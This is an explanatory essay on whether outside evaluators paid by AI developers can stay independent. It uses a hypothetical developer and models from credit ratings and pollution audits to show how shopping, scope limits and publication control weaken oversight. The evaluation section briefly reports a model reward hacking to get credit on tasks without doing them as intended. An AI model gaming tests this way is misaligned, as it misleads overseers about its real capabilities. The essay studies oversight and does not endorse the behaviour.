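# Can evaluators paid by AI developers stay independent?

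## What independence means for an evaluator the developer pays

Companies that build advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test their own models before release. They also bring in outsiders to run further tests or to review the company's evidence that a model is safe. Some of these outsiders are government institutes. Others are non-profit research groups or commercial firms. For these, the company usually picks the evaluator, negotiates the contract in private and often pays the bill. In a developer-pays arrangement, the developer both chooses the evaluator and pays it. The question is whether an evaluator in that position can report findings the developer does not want to hear.

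Developers will soon be paying more evaluators. In December 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A month earlier Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, had objected that the accord calls for independent assessments without saying who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The accord does leave these points out, though Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules.

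### Testing, auditing and certifying

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how outside scrutiny of AI companies should work, uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses an AI system or the organisation behind it. In the most common kind, the evaluator gives a model tasks and scores what it does. A capability test checks whether the model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. A safeguard test checks whether the filters and monitors around the model stop a determined user from getting its help with something dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, makes the same distinction. The same product can get very different results on the two tests.

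An auditor examines a company's records, practices and claims, as well as its model, to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the company meets a standard. To audit safeguards, an evaluator might interview staff, read the log of past incidents and check that the version it tested is the version customers use. Brundage and colleagues argue that an evaluator can draw conclusions about the company only by examining it this broadly, because a company with a well-guarded public product may also have a riskier model that only employees use.

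In certification, an evaluator declares whether a product or a company meets a fixed standard, and buyers or regulators act on the declaration without examining the evidence themselves. The standard has to be precise enough that a product or company can clearly fail it, and Brundage and colleagues find no generally accepted standard of that kind for advanced AI. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from an agency of the US Commerce Department, records one proposal to keep AI audits as close as possible to yes-or-no questions, because auditors might be liable for false assurance. It adds that without agreed standards, auditors may end up weighing many factors. Looser criteria leave more of the verdict to the evaluator's judgement, so any bias in that judgement matters more.

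### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants have long audited the clients who pay them, and their profession distinguishes two kinds of independence. An evaluator is independent in fact if the client's interests do not sway its findings, and independent in appearance if an informed outsider would believe that they do not. ICAEW's *Code of Ethics* (2026), which binds chartered accountants in England and Wales, tells members to apply a "reasonable and informed third party test". In an older edition of the international code, IESBA's *Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants*, this third party weighs all the facts available to the accountant at the time. So neither the suspicion of someone who knows nothing about the engagement nor the accountant's own confidence settles the matter.

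An evaluator's finances do not determine whether its judgement is impartial. A firm that lives on one client's fees may still report exactly what it found, while an unpaid academic who admires the company may favour it in every close call. Outsiders cannot observe impartiality directly, so they have to judge by the evaluator's circumstances. They depend on that judgement most when a report leaves out the facts behind its conclusion, because they can then check only the evaluator. Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes auditors who study a developer's private evidence and then tell the public, in effect, that "based on private facts, things look ok".

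An evaluator that lacks independence in fact may cater to clients, which means relaxing its own standard to win or keep them. Some catering is deliberate, as when an analyst knows that a flaw is serious but reports it as minor. People who mean to be honest can also cater without realising it. They look harder for mistakes behind an unwelcome result than behind a welcome one, or stop testing once the number looks comfortable, and they believe the verdict they sign. Brundage and colleagues warn of "conscious or unconscious bias" towards the client wherever auditors compete for contracts from the companies they audit, though they don't measure either. The threat of a fine or a ruined reputation may deter someone who knows that a report is false, but it is much less likely to deter someone who thinks the report is true.

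### Six points at which a client can influence the result

A developer can affect what the public learns from an evaluation when it chooses the evaluator, when it sets the scope and access, when the evaluator judges ambiguous evidence, when the report is edited, when someone decides whether to publish it, and when the contract comes up for renewal.

Larkfield, an imaginary developer, is about to release a model. The company's safety policy requires extra safeguards before release for any model that can complete 30% or more of a set of network break-in tasks. Adding the safeguards would take two months. Larkfield wants an outside evaluator to run the test.

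Larkfield talks to three firms about evaluating its model. Two of them propose to build special tools for the model and let it attempt each task many times. The third, Osier, proposes one standard set-up with a fixed budget. Larkfield's engineers already know that the model does far better with more attempts, and Larkfield hires Osier, which has a respectable method and the lowest price. This is shopping, in which a developer approaches several evaluators and uses only the most favourable. Osier has done nothing wrong and may never learn of the other two firms. The public won't learn of them either, because, as Brundage and colleagues report, contracts of this kind are confidential and some companies do not even name the evaluators they use.

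The contract then fixes the scope and access, giving Osier three weeks, 40 tasks, the version meant for the public and a cap on computing per attempt. Such terms can decide a result before the work starts. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. An evaluator limited to 10 million tokens would have published an accurate figure that understated the danger. Developers have honest reasons to set limits, including secrecy and cost. But Desai warns that a reader who sees only the favourable conclusion may take it for an endorsement of everything the contract left out.

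Osier's test gives an ambiguous result. The model completes 10 of the 40 tasks, or 25%. On four others, one of Osier's own tools crashes when the model is one step from the goal. If those four count as successes, the score rises to 35% and the release has to wait. Osier's analysts could defend either count. New runs would settle the question, but the three weeks are nearly over.

Real evaluations involve choices with effects at least as large. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. OpenAI reports that METR first put OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, meaning the model had exploited a shortcut in the test to get credit without doing the work as intended. Without those runs, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Nothing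 suggests that METR was favouring OpenAI, but the gap shows how much one decision about what counts as a success can change the result.

Osier settles on 25% and describes the four crashed runs in a separate paragraph. Larkfield reads the draft, corrects a wrong version number, and asks Osier to cut the paragraph on the crashed runs, saying it gives away attack methods. Both requests sound reasonable, and the second may be sincere. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a chance to correct facts, but they would put the company's objections and the auditor's answers on record where appropriate, and send disputes over redaction to arbitration. Osier's contract provides for none of this, so Osier cuts the paragraph.

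Larkfield also decides whether to publish the result, under a contract clause that resembles a real one. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reprints contract terms that require evaluators to submit their work to OpenAI for written approval before they publish it. The same terms treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews such work for confidentiality and accuracy, and several evaluators have published detailed reports after its review. In its system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and risks, Larkfield prints one sentence saying that an outside evaluator found the model below the threshold. If the score had been 35%, Larkfield could have printed nothing. A developer that publishes only its good results produces inflation, meaning a published record more favourable than the truth,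 even if every evaluator it hires is scrupulous.

Six months later, Larkfield has another model to test and must decide whether to rehire Osier, which gets 40% of its income from Larkfield. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields typically see a threat to independence once a single client supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. They suspect that AI auditors will struggle to stay under such a limit because there are so few leading developers. Osier's analysts were already thinking about renewal when they decided how to count the crashed runs. Paying the same fee whatever the result does not solve this problem. OpenAI states that it never makes payment contingent on findings. Brundage and colleagues support such a rule but consider it insufficient, since an evaluator may still believe that future work depends on pleasing the client.

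Readers need more than an honest evaluator. Nobody in this case lied, but Larkfield chose the evaluator, set the limits and controlled publication, and it didn't need Osier to be lenient to do any of that. A more independent-minded Osier might have counted the crashed runs differently or refused to cut the paragraph, but it could not have widened its own contract or published a report that Larkfield wanted to withhold.

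### Money, access and personal ties

Fees are the most visible way a developer can influence an evaluator. OpenAI says it offers compensation to all its outside assessors and that some decline, but those who decline still need OpenAI to give them access. Access dependence is reliance on a developer's goodwill for models, data and staff time, and it can exist without any payment. Brundage and colleagues describe its effect as an implicit pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that might lose an evaluator its access to the next model. The strength of this pressure depends on the kind of work the evaluator does. Buck writes that Redwood mostly avoids the problem because it relies little on official relationships with developers and could survive losing them. An organisation that exists to test models before release relies heavily on those relationships and could not count on surviving without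 them.

Personal ties influence individual analysts. Evaluators and developers recruit from the same small pool of specialists, so an analyst may have worked at the company under evaluation, hope to work there next year or own some of its shares. Brundage and colleagues observe that many of the people best able to audit AI companies hold such shares, and that banning them all might leave too few auditors. They would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Although shares are a financial interest, they belong to the analyst and keep their value no matter who pays the evaluator. If a government fund took over paying Osier's fees, Osier would still need Larkfield's permission to see the next model, and its analysts would still have former colleagues there.

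### Two older industries with the same arrangement

Outside evaluation of advanced AI is only a few years old, so most of the evidence on how clients affect the evaluators they pay comes from other industries. Credit rating agencies, such as Moody's and S&P, grade how likely a borrower is to repay a bond or other debt. The borrower, or issuer, usually chooses and pays the agency, while the investors who buy the debt rely on the grade. This arrangement is called "issuer-pays". Economists have compared many grades from before the 2008 financial crisis with the losses that followed.

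Classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register and DNV, are private bodies that set technical rules for ships, survey them and certify that they comply. The shipowner or builder pays for this, and insurers, cargo owners and the states that register the ships rely on the certificate. Government inspectors later board many of the same ships in port, so the certificates can be compared with the inspectors' findings.

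## What economic models predict when the evaluated party pays

Most economic models of evaluators paid by their clients are about credit rating agencies. These agencies used to sell their ratings to investors by subscription. They switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s, partly because high-speed photocopiers had let investors read the rating books without paying, according to *Credit rating industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2013), a survey of the models. After the 2008 financial crisis, economists tried to explain why so many products made from mortgages had received top ratings shortly before they failed. In some of their models, every agency gives its honest opinion, but issuers publish only the opinions they like, which is called ratings shopping. In others, an agency knowingly gives a bad product a good rating because it expects to earn more, which is called ratings catering. Making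 evaluators more honest would stop catering, but clients could still shop for favorable ratings.

### Shopping among honest evaluators

Skreta and Veldkamp wanted to explain why ratings became inflated only in the years before the crisis, even though issuers had been paying for them since the 1970s. In their 2009 model, each agency's rating is an unbiased forecast of what a product is worth, so its errors average out to zero. The issuer sees the ratings and chooses which to publish. Investors take the published rating at face value, without allowing for any the issuer withheld. The issuer therefore publishes the highest, and investors pay too much even though no agency has inflated its rating.

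In the model, complexity leads issuers to shop for ratings. Agencies nearly agree about a simple bond, so an issuer gains little by choosing among them. They disagree more about a complicated product, so the highest rating overstates its quality by more. An issuer that never shopped for ratings on its ordinary bonds may start when it begins to sell bundles of mortgages.

The agencies' fees made rating shopping easy. The law professor John Coffee testified to the US Senate in 2008 that an issuer paid one fee to learn the likely grade and a second only if it then wanted the agency to deliver that grade (quoted in Jeon and Lovo). *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) quotes Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's Investors Service, acknowledging that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on".

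Choosing the most favourable of several opinions creates a bias even if each evaluator is right on average, and the bias grows with the number of opinions. Suppose that evaluators' errors are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero, with about two thirds of them within one standard deviation of zero. The more favourable of two opinions is then too favourable by 0.56 standard deviations on average, the most favourable of three by 0.85 and the most favourable of five by 1.16.

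Larkfield, the imaginary developer of the previous section, wants its model to score below 30% on a set of network break-in tasks. Suppose its true score is 33%. If evaluators' scores have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the lowest of three scores averages 31.3%, and Larkfield usually still has to add its safeguards. If the standard deviation is 6 points, because the test is harder to run well, the lowest of three averages 27.9%. Larkfield can then publish a score from an honest evaluator and release the model at once.

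The same thing happens when evaluators only pass or fail a system. If three independent evaluators each wrongly pass 20% of unsafe systems, the chance that all three fail an unsafe system is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A developer that takes an unsafe system to all three therefore has about a 49% chance of getting at least one pass.

Real evaluators' errors are unlikely to be independent, because they read the same papers, use similar tools and may work from the same documents supplied by the client. When errors are correlated, evaluators' results differ less, so the client gains less by choosing among them. If each pair of evaluators' errors has a correlation of 0.5, every figure for the best score is multiplied by √(1 − 0.5), or about 0.71. For pass-or-fail evaluations, suppose that one unsafe system in ten has a flaw that no evaluator's method can find, and that each evaluator independently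 passes one in nine of the rest. Each evaluator still wrongly passes 20% of unsafe systems, but the client gains less from trying additional evaluators than it would if all their errors were independent.

| Evaluators tried | Average error of the best score, independent errors (standard deviations) | Same, with correlation of 0.5 | Chance of at least one wrong pass, independent errors | Same, with a shared blind spot |
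|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 36% | 29% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 49% | 37% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 67% | 50% |

Correlation also weakens the obvious defence, which is to make the client show every report. A regulator that required passes from all three evaluators would let through 0.8% of unsafe systems if the evaluators' errors were independent, but about 10% with the shared blind spot.

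Readers can partly protect themselves. Someone who knew that Larkfield had tried three evaluators could add 0.85 standard deviations back to the score. In Bolton and colleagues' model, which also allows shopping, experienced investors assume that a missing grade was bad. Readers can do neither when confidential contracts hide the other evaluations.

Skreta and Veldkamp assume that every forecast is honest, so their model leaves out any temptation for the agencies to distort their ratings. They also assume that investors never learn to discount the ratings, which is more plausible in a new market than in an old one. The calculation of the best of several opinions also ignores the cost of an evaluation. If each one takes weeks of work, few clients will pay for five and discard four. But clients can still ask each firm how it would run the test, as Larkfield did, and hire the one whose method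 is likely to give the lowest score.

### When leniency pays

If an evaluator finds a system unsafe but the client wants a pass, how much would the evaluator gain by giving one?

Call the evaluator's future income from all its clients V. If it reports the truth, there is some chance h that the client leaves because of the report and takes its future fees, C, elsewhere. The honest evaluator can therefore expect V − hC. If it gives a false pass, it may earn something extra now, F, such as a fee that the client pays only for a pass, or a consulting contract. There is also a chance q that someone exposes the false pass, in which case the evaluator loses all its future income. A lenient evaluator can expect F + (1 − q)V. Leniency pays when this is larger than V − hC, which simplifies to:

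F + hC > qV

The left side is what the evaluator gains by pleasing the client. The right side is the expected cost of exposure, where V is the evaluator's reputational stake, the future income it would lose if caught giving a false pass.

Suppose an evaluator gets no extra fee for a pass and expects a future income of 30 from three equal clients, each worth 10. If an honest fail has a 50% chance of losing the client, it costs the evaluator 5 on average. If exposure for a false pass would cost the evaluator all 30, honesty is more profitable only when the chance of exposure is above 5/30, or about 17%. If the same income came from thirty equal clients, each worth 1, an honest fail would cost 0.5 on average, and honesty would be more profitable when the chance of exposure is above about 1.7%.

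With F at zero, honesty is more profitable only if the chance of exposure exceeds h times the client's share of the evaluator's income, regardless of the evaluator's total income. Osier, the firm that tested Larkfield's model, gets 40% of its income from Larkfield, so at the same h the chance of exposure would have to exceed 20% for honesty to be more profitable. That threshold would be 5% or 7.5% under the limits of 10% and 15% of fees that Brundage and colleagues cite from other fields.

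An extra fee for a false pass raises the chance of exposure needed to make honesty more profitable, and it has the largest effect on the evaluator with many clients. If the fee is 2, that chance rises from 17% to 23% for the evaluator with three clients, and from 1.7% to 8.3% for the one with thirty. Having many clients gives little protection against a large enough bonus for passing.

The chance of exposure may be much lower than the chance that something goes wrong. If an unsafe system has a 20% chance of causing visible harm, and investigators have a 50% chance of tracing that harm back to a false pass, then the chance of exposure (q) is 10%. That is enough to keep the evaluator with thirty clients honest, but not the evaluator with three. If exposure would cost an evaluator only half its future income, the chance of exposure needed to keep it honest doubles. Harm that appears ten years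 later also deters less than harm that appears next month, because the evaluator keeps what it earns in between.

The inequality describes an evaluator that knows the truth and cares only about money, so it doesn't cover unconscious catering. Conscience, professional pride and the threat of prosecution would all make honesty more likely.

### Three models of catering

Bolton and colleagues concentrate on the extra fee. In their model, half of all investments are good and never default, and the other half are bad and sometimes default. An agency's test of an investment is right more often than wrong. The issuer hears the proposed grade before paying, and pays only for a grade it wants to publish. A bad grade therefore earns the agency nothing, and F is the whole fee. If an agency calls an investment good against its own test result and the investment then defaults, investors discover the lie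 and ignore the agency from then on.

Suppose the test is right 90% of the time and 30% of bad investments default. An investment that fails the test then defaults with probability 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%, so the agency gains by lying if the fee is more than 27% of its future profits. In a boom, when perhaps only 10% of bad investments default, the threshold falls to 9%.

The agency's fee depends on who reads the grades. Bolton and colleagues divide investors into sophisticated ones, who understand the agency's incentives, and trusting ones, who don't question the grade. The trusting ones might be pension fund managers whose pay hardly depends on how their investments turn out. An issuer can overcharge them for a bad product with a good grade, and the agency takes a share of the gain through its fee. Bolton and colleagues expect more grade inflation in booms, when more investors are trusting and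 fewer bad products fail, and for issuers that are large or come back often. A more accurate test has no clear effect on inflation, because it makes a good grade worth more to the issuer but also makes a product that fails the test more likely to default and expose the lie.

In this model, having an agency that inflates its grades is worse than having no agency. Sophisticated investors ignore the grades and don't buy at the prices issuers then charge, while trusting investors buy too much.

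Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can always tell, after a default, whether the agency lied, an assumption they call "somewhat extreme". Real investors often can't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake, so agencies are less likely to be exposed and would inflate their grades more than in the model. The main version also treats the value of the agency's reputation as fixed, so it can't show how an agency builds its reputation.

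Linda DeAngelo had worked out the effect of client size for auditors much earlier, in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981). An auditor spends a lot of time learning a new client's business, and a client that changed auditors would have to go through that again. The current auditor can therefore charge more for later audits than they cost to do. It would lose this surplus if the client left, which gives it a reason to stay quiet about an error in the accounts. But if its silence were discovered, it could also lose the surplus it earns from its other clients. DeAngelo compares that surplus to collateral and concludes that an auditor with many clients has less reason to cheat for any one of them. For such an auditor, C in the inequality is small relative to V, though strictly both should measure the surplus over cost, not the whole fee.

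DeAngelo treats the audit firm as a single decision-maker. In practice, one partner may handle one big client and depend on it for most of their pay. The firm with thirty equal clients needs only a 1.7% chance of exposure to prefer honesty. A partner whose whole income comes from one of those clients, and who has the same 50% chance of losing it, needs a 50% chance of exposure. The firm's large reputational stake then protects the public only if the firm supervises that partner closely. DeAngelo also assumes that the other clients want an honest auditor. If most of them prefer a lenient one, exposure might not drive them away.

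Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, ask whether a good reputation gives a rating agency a reason to stay honest. Their model has a single agency, and investors don't know which of two kinds it is. One kind always tells the truth, and the other says whatever earns it the most over time. The agency earns a fee only when it gives a good grade, because a project with a bad grade never goes ahead. As investors grow more confident that the agency is the truthful kind, its good grades become more valuable and it can charge more for them.

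An agency of the second kind tells the truth while it builds its reputation, then uses that reputation to sell false grades at a high price. Mathis and colleagues find that this happens when complex products supply a large enough part of the agency's income. Whatever its reputation, the agency then grades too leniently some of the time, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates every grade it can. Concern for its reputation keeps the agency honest only if it earns enough from other work, because it would lose that income if its reputation were ruined.

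A strong reputation can also limit how much trust an agency loses after a failure. Suppose 5% of the products a truthful agency passes fail anyway, compared with 20% for an agency that inflates its ratings. Investors who were 95% sure an agency was truthful should still be about 83% sure after seeing one failure, while investors who were only 50% sure should drop to 20%. The agency with the better reputation could therefore give a false pass at less risk to its reputation.

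Mathis and colleagues model only one agency, so they can't show how a competitor would affect it. They also assume that the public learns only from failures, whereas an issuer knows its own product and can tell when an agency has been generous. Jeon and Lovo describe a model by Sivan Frenkel in which an agency has separate reputations among investors and issuers, so its regular clients can know it as lenient while investors still think it is strict. Clients must deal with the agency often enough to notice its leniency, so an evaluator could best maintain both reputations in a market with a few large, repeat clients.

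Jeon and Lovo find that reputation can keep agencies truthful under some conditions. The agency must not earn much more from a good grade than from a bad one. Its tests must be reasonably accurate, and it must not be too impatient to build a reputation. Issuers also must not already see it as very strict, because a very strict agency can attract more clients by relaxing its standards a little.

### Mistakes without favouritism

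An evaluator may also make mistakes because it didn't work hard enough. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh model an agency whose effort nobody else can observe, so whoever orders the rating must use the terms of payment to motivate careful work. The agency makes larger errors when the rated firm orders the rating than when investors do, and in both cases the errors are larger than would be best for society. They also find that rewarding the agency for both its first grade and later corrections can make it slow to admit mistakes.

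In Bolton and colleagues' model, paying a rating agency the same amount in advance, whatever it finds, removes its reason to inflate ratings. But if the agency can choose how carefully to test after it has the money, and nobody can check, it will do as little as possible. Issuers know this and stop hiring agencies. A flat fee therefore needs someone to check the quality of the work, and Bolton and colleagues recommend oversight of the agencies' methods.

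A rating agency that worries about looking competent may distort its ratings even if it doesn't care what the issuer wants. Mariano (2008) shows that it may ignore its own findings and even contradict what everyone already knows. A monopoly agency can be too cautious, giving bad grades to projects its own evidence suggests are good. Agencies with competitors become bolder and can give good grades to projects they have reason to think are bad. This boldness would inflate ratings even without a conflict of interest.

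Part of the problem is that nobody can check a bad grade. If investors refuse to fund a project because an agency called it bad, the project never goes ahead, and they never find out whether the agency was right. This may suit an established agency, but it can make a new one fail, as Jeon and Lovo show in a model. The new agency has limited time to prove that it is better than the incumbent. Every honest bad grade uses up some of that time and proves nothing, so the new agency can't credibly promise to report what it finds. In this model, it can't displace the incumbent unless the incumbent first damages its own reputation.

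This depends on people acting on the bad grade. If the issuer went ahead anyway, it would eventually become clear who had been right. Similarly, if a developer fixes its system after failing an evaluation, the predicted harm doesn't happen, so the outcome doesn't show that the evaluator was right.

### What competition does

Adding a competitor changes every term in the leniency condition. A client that has an alternative is more likely to leave after a bad report. If that probability, h, rises from 10% to 50%, the chance of exposure needed to keep an evaluator with three equal clients honest rises from about 3% to 17%. Competition also tends to lower fees, so an evaluator can earn less from a false pass but also has less future income to lose. Jeon and Lovo cite a model by Roland Strausz in which lower fees make an evaluator easier to bribe. But a competitor may also contradict a false pass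 and expose it. Readers who stop trusting one evaluator can turn to another, so exposure does more damage to an evaluator with competitors than to a monopolist.

Bolton and colleagues compare a market with one agency to a market with two. The second agency could give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance to get a good grade. When two honest agencies disagree, the issuer can publish the good grade and sell to trusting investors at a high price. If the agencies are honest in both markets, investors and issuers together do better with one agency. If the agencies inflate grades in both markets, the outcome is equally bad, or slightly worse with two agencies if each has its own running costs.

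In this model, two agencies do better than one only when both would be honest and a single agency would not. This can happen because the first good grade is worth more to an issuer than the second. Each of two agencies can charge only for what its grade adds to the other's, so it can charge less for a false grade than a lone agency could. This keeps both honest only if few investors are trusting and the second opinion adds little information.

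Even that advantage disappears in a two-period version of the model, where an agency's reputation is worth exactly what it can earn in the second period. Lower fees then reduce the gain from inflating grades and the loss from exposure by the same proportion. Whether there is one agency or two, each will therefore inflate its grades if the weight it gives to second-period profits, relative to first-period profits, is less than 1 divided by the chance of exposure. At the 27% chance worked out earlier, an agency would have to value future profits about 3.7 times as much as present ones to stay honest.

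*Credit Rating and Competition* (Camanho, Deb and Liu, 2010) also finds that agencies inflate ratings more when they compete than when there is only one. In an earlier version of their paper, Kashyap and Kovrijnykh similarly find that competing agencies lower their fees, work less carefully and make more mistakes. They also find that ratings tend to be worse for new kinds of product. Bizzotto studies how hard issuers work to make a good product. A monopolist agency gets all the benefit of an honest reputation, while a competing agency gets only some of it. Issuers therefore work harder under a monopoly if agencies care a lot about their reputations, but competition can make issuers work harder if agencies don't care much.

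After reviewing these models and others, Jeon and Lovo conclude that theory gives no general answer on whether more competition is good. But much of the case against competition comes from the client's power to choose which ratings to publish. Bolton and colleagues show that two agencies would always prefer to be honest if issuers had to buy both of their ratings. Issuers could no longer shop for the better rating, and investors would see all the information available. This would restore the usual argument that two opinions are better than one, although an agency would still gain nothing by working harder than its competitor, and the model doesn't rule out both agencies missing the same problems.

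### When a pass brings legal benefits

A pass can be valuable to a client because the law attaches benefits to it, as well as because people believe it. In 1936, as Jeon and Lovo recount, a US regulator told national banks to buy only bonds that at least two rating manuals graded as reasonably safe. Later rules let financial firms hold less capital against bonds with high grades, and from 1975 only grades from agencies that the Securities and Exchange Commission recognised counted for this purpose. An issuer with a high grade could then sell to buyers it could not otherwise sell to, whether or not they thought the grade was accurate.

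*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) models how a rating agency responds to rules that favour highly rated products. In the model, these rules always increase the number of products with high ratings, but they can make the ratings either more or less informative. If the legal advantage is large enough, the agency earns more by giving out high ratings than by finding out which products deserve them.

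An example with invented figures shows how this can happen without fooling anybody. An agency tests 100 products, of which 60 are good. Buyers would pay 10 more for a product with a reliable pass, and the law makes any pass worth a further 5. The agency can charge issuers the full value of a pass. If it passes only the good products, it earns 60 × 15, or 900. If it passes everything, buyers place no value on its passes, and it earns only the legal benefit of 100 × 5, or 500, so it stays honest. If the legal benefit is 20, the agency earns 60 × 30, or 1,800, by passing only the good products and 100 × 20, or 2,000, by passing everything. Passing everything becomes more profitable once the legal benefit exceeds 15, or 10 if each honest test costs the agency 2.

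The threat of exposure doesn't deter this agency, because everyone already knows that its passes mean nothing. In the leniency condition, V should include only the income that exposure would take away, and fees for a legal benefit may continue after exposure. This fits the view of the law professor Frank Partnoy, whom Jeon and Lovo cite, that rating agencies sell "regulatory licenses". As support for his view, Jeon and Lovo note that the main agencies remained very powerful after the crisis had ruined their reputations, but they think the older view, that agencies depend on their reputations, is also partly true.

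Regulators tied investments to ratings because a bank or fund manager can take risks with other people's money, but Jeon and Lovo point out that very few models of these rules include that risk. A model without it can show that the rules make ratings less accurate, but not whether savers would be better off if regulators dropped them.

A fixed pass mark also encourages clients to do just enough to pass. In an extension of Bolton and colleagues' model, an issuer that gets a bad grade can repackage its product by keeping the riskiest part and selling the rest, which it makes just safe enough to earn a good grade. The agency doesn't lie, but trusting investors can't tell a product that barely passed from one that passed easily, so they pay the same for both and buy too much. A developer could likewise adjust its system until it just met a safety standard, and a certificate marked only "pass"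 wouldn't show how small the margin was.

Cole and Cooley (2014), in *Rating Agencies*, use their own model to defend agencies that issuers pay. In it, concern for reputation keeps ratings in line with sound judgements of risk, and they worry more about regulators' reliance on ratings than about who pays. Mathis and colleagues describe the same kind of business but reach nearly the opposite conclusion about reputation. Which conclusion is closer to the truth depends largely on how much of an evaluator's income comes from customers who would leave if it were wrong. When the law requires an agency's ratings, issuers can keep paying for them even if no investor trusts the agency.

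## Experiments on evaluators paid by one side

It is hard to tell from ordinary market records whether payment makes evaluators lenient, because companies choose their evaluators. A company with something to hide may seek out a lenient evaluator, while a company with a clean record may hire a strict one to prove it. If the first company gets a better report than it deserves, the evaluator may have been trying to keep the client or may have been lenient with everyone. Experimenters can separate these explanations by deciding at random who works for whom, or on what terms, so that the groups they compare otherwise differ only by chance.

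### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. In response, the state's High Court ordered heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor (3ie, *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, 2019). Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor's team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the waste water and boiler smoke, and sent its readings to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

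The scheme had strict rules. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 factories a year. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that hardly anyone believed the reports despite these rules. A proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800), but factories paid 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the samples. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

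The regulator let the researchers test a different system on 473 small and medium-sized factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About nine in ten made textiles. The researchers picked 233 at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The experiment covered the audits of 2009 and 2010.

The new system had four parts. The first was assignment, meaning that someone other than the client chooses the evaluator. The researchers picked an auditor for each factory at random, and the factory had to accept the choice. The second was a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which the auditor received from a central fund the researchers had raised for the study. The fee covered the samples and left a small profit.

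The third part was the back-check, in which a second party repeats some of an evaluator's work to check its accuracy. Engineering colleges that never audited this kind of factory returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings the colleges would repeat. If the colleges chose each reading independently, an auditor who falsified one reading at each of ten factories would have about an 89% chance that the colleges would repeat at least one of the false readings.

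In the second year, the researchers added pay for accuracy. They ranked auditors by how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay was still 45,000 rupees per audit.

### Reports and emissions under the new system

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at factories still under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements in the same places.

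For soot and dust from boilers, auditors under the old system reported that 7% of factories were over the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% were. Auditors also put 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. An invented reading just below the limit would clear the factory and still look plausible. Some factories were much cleaner than their auditors reported, which suggests that those auditors never took measurements there.

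Pollution varies from day to day, so accurate readings taken ten days apart may differ, but those differences should go in each direction about equally often. Under the old system, the differences mostly favoured the factories. Across all pollutants, 56% of the colleges' readings were within the limit, compared with about 84% of the auditors'. Duflo and colleagues treat the 29-percentage-point gap as the rate of false reports of compliance. Under the new system, that rate fell by 23 points, or about 80%.

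| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Same, water pollutants | 27% | 11% |
| Same, air pollutants | 31% | about zero |
| Soot and dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Same, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

The new system didn't end false reporting. Auditors still reported far more factories as just below the soot and dust limit than the colleges did, and they falsely reported about one in nine water readings as compliant.

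Any difference in honesty between the firms that volunteered for the new system and those that didn't could explain only part of the improvement. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, as nine had in the first. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one. So a firm's record under one set of terms is a poor guide to how it will report under another.

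Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other factories. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research centre that worked on the study, gives the reduction as 28%. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

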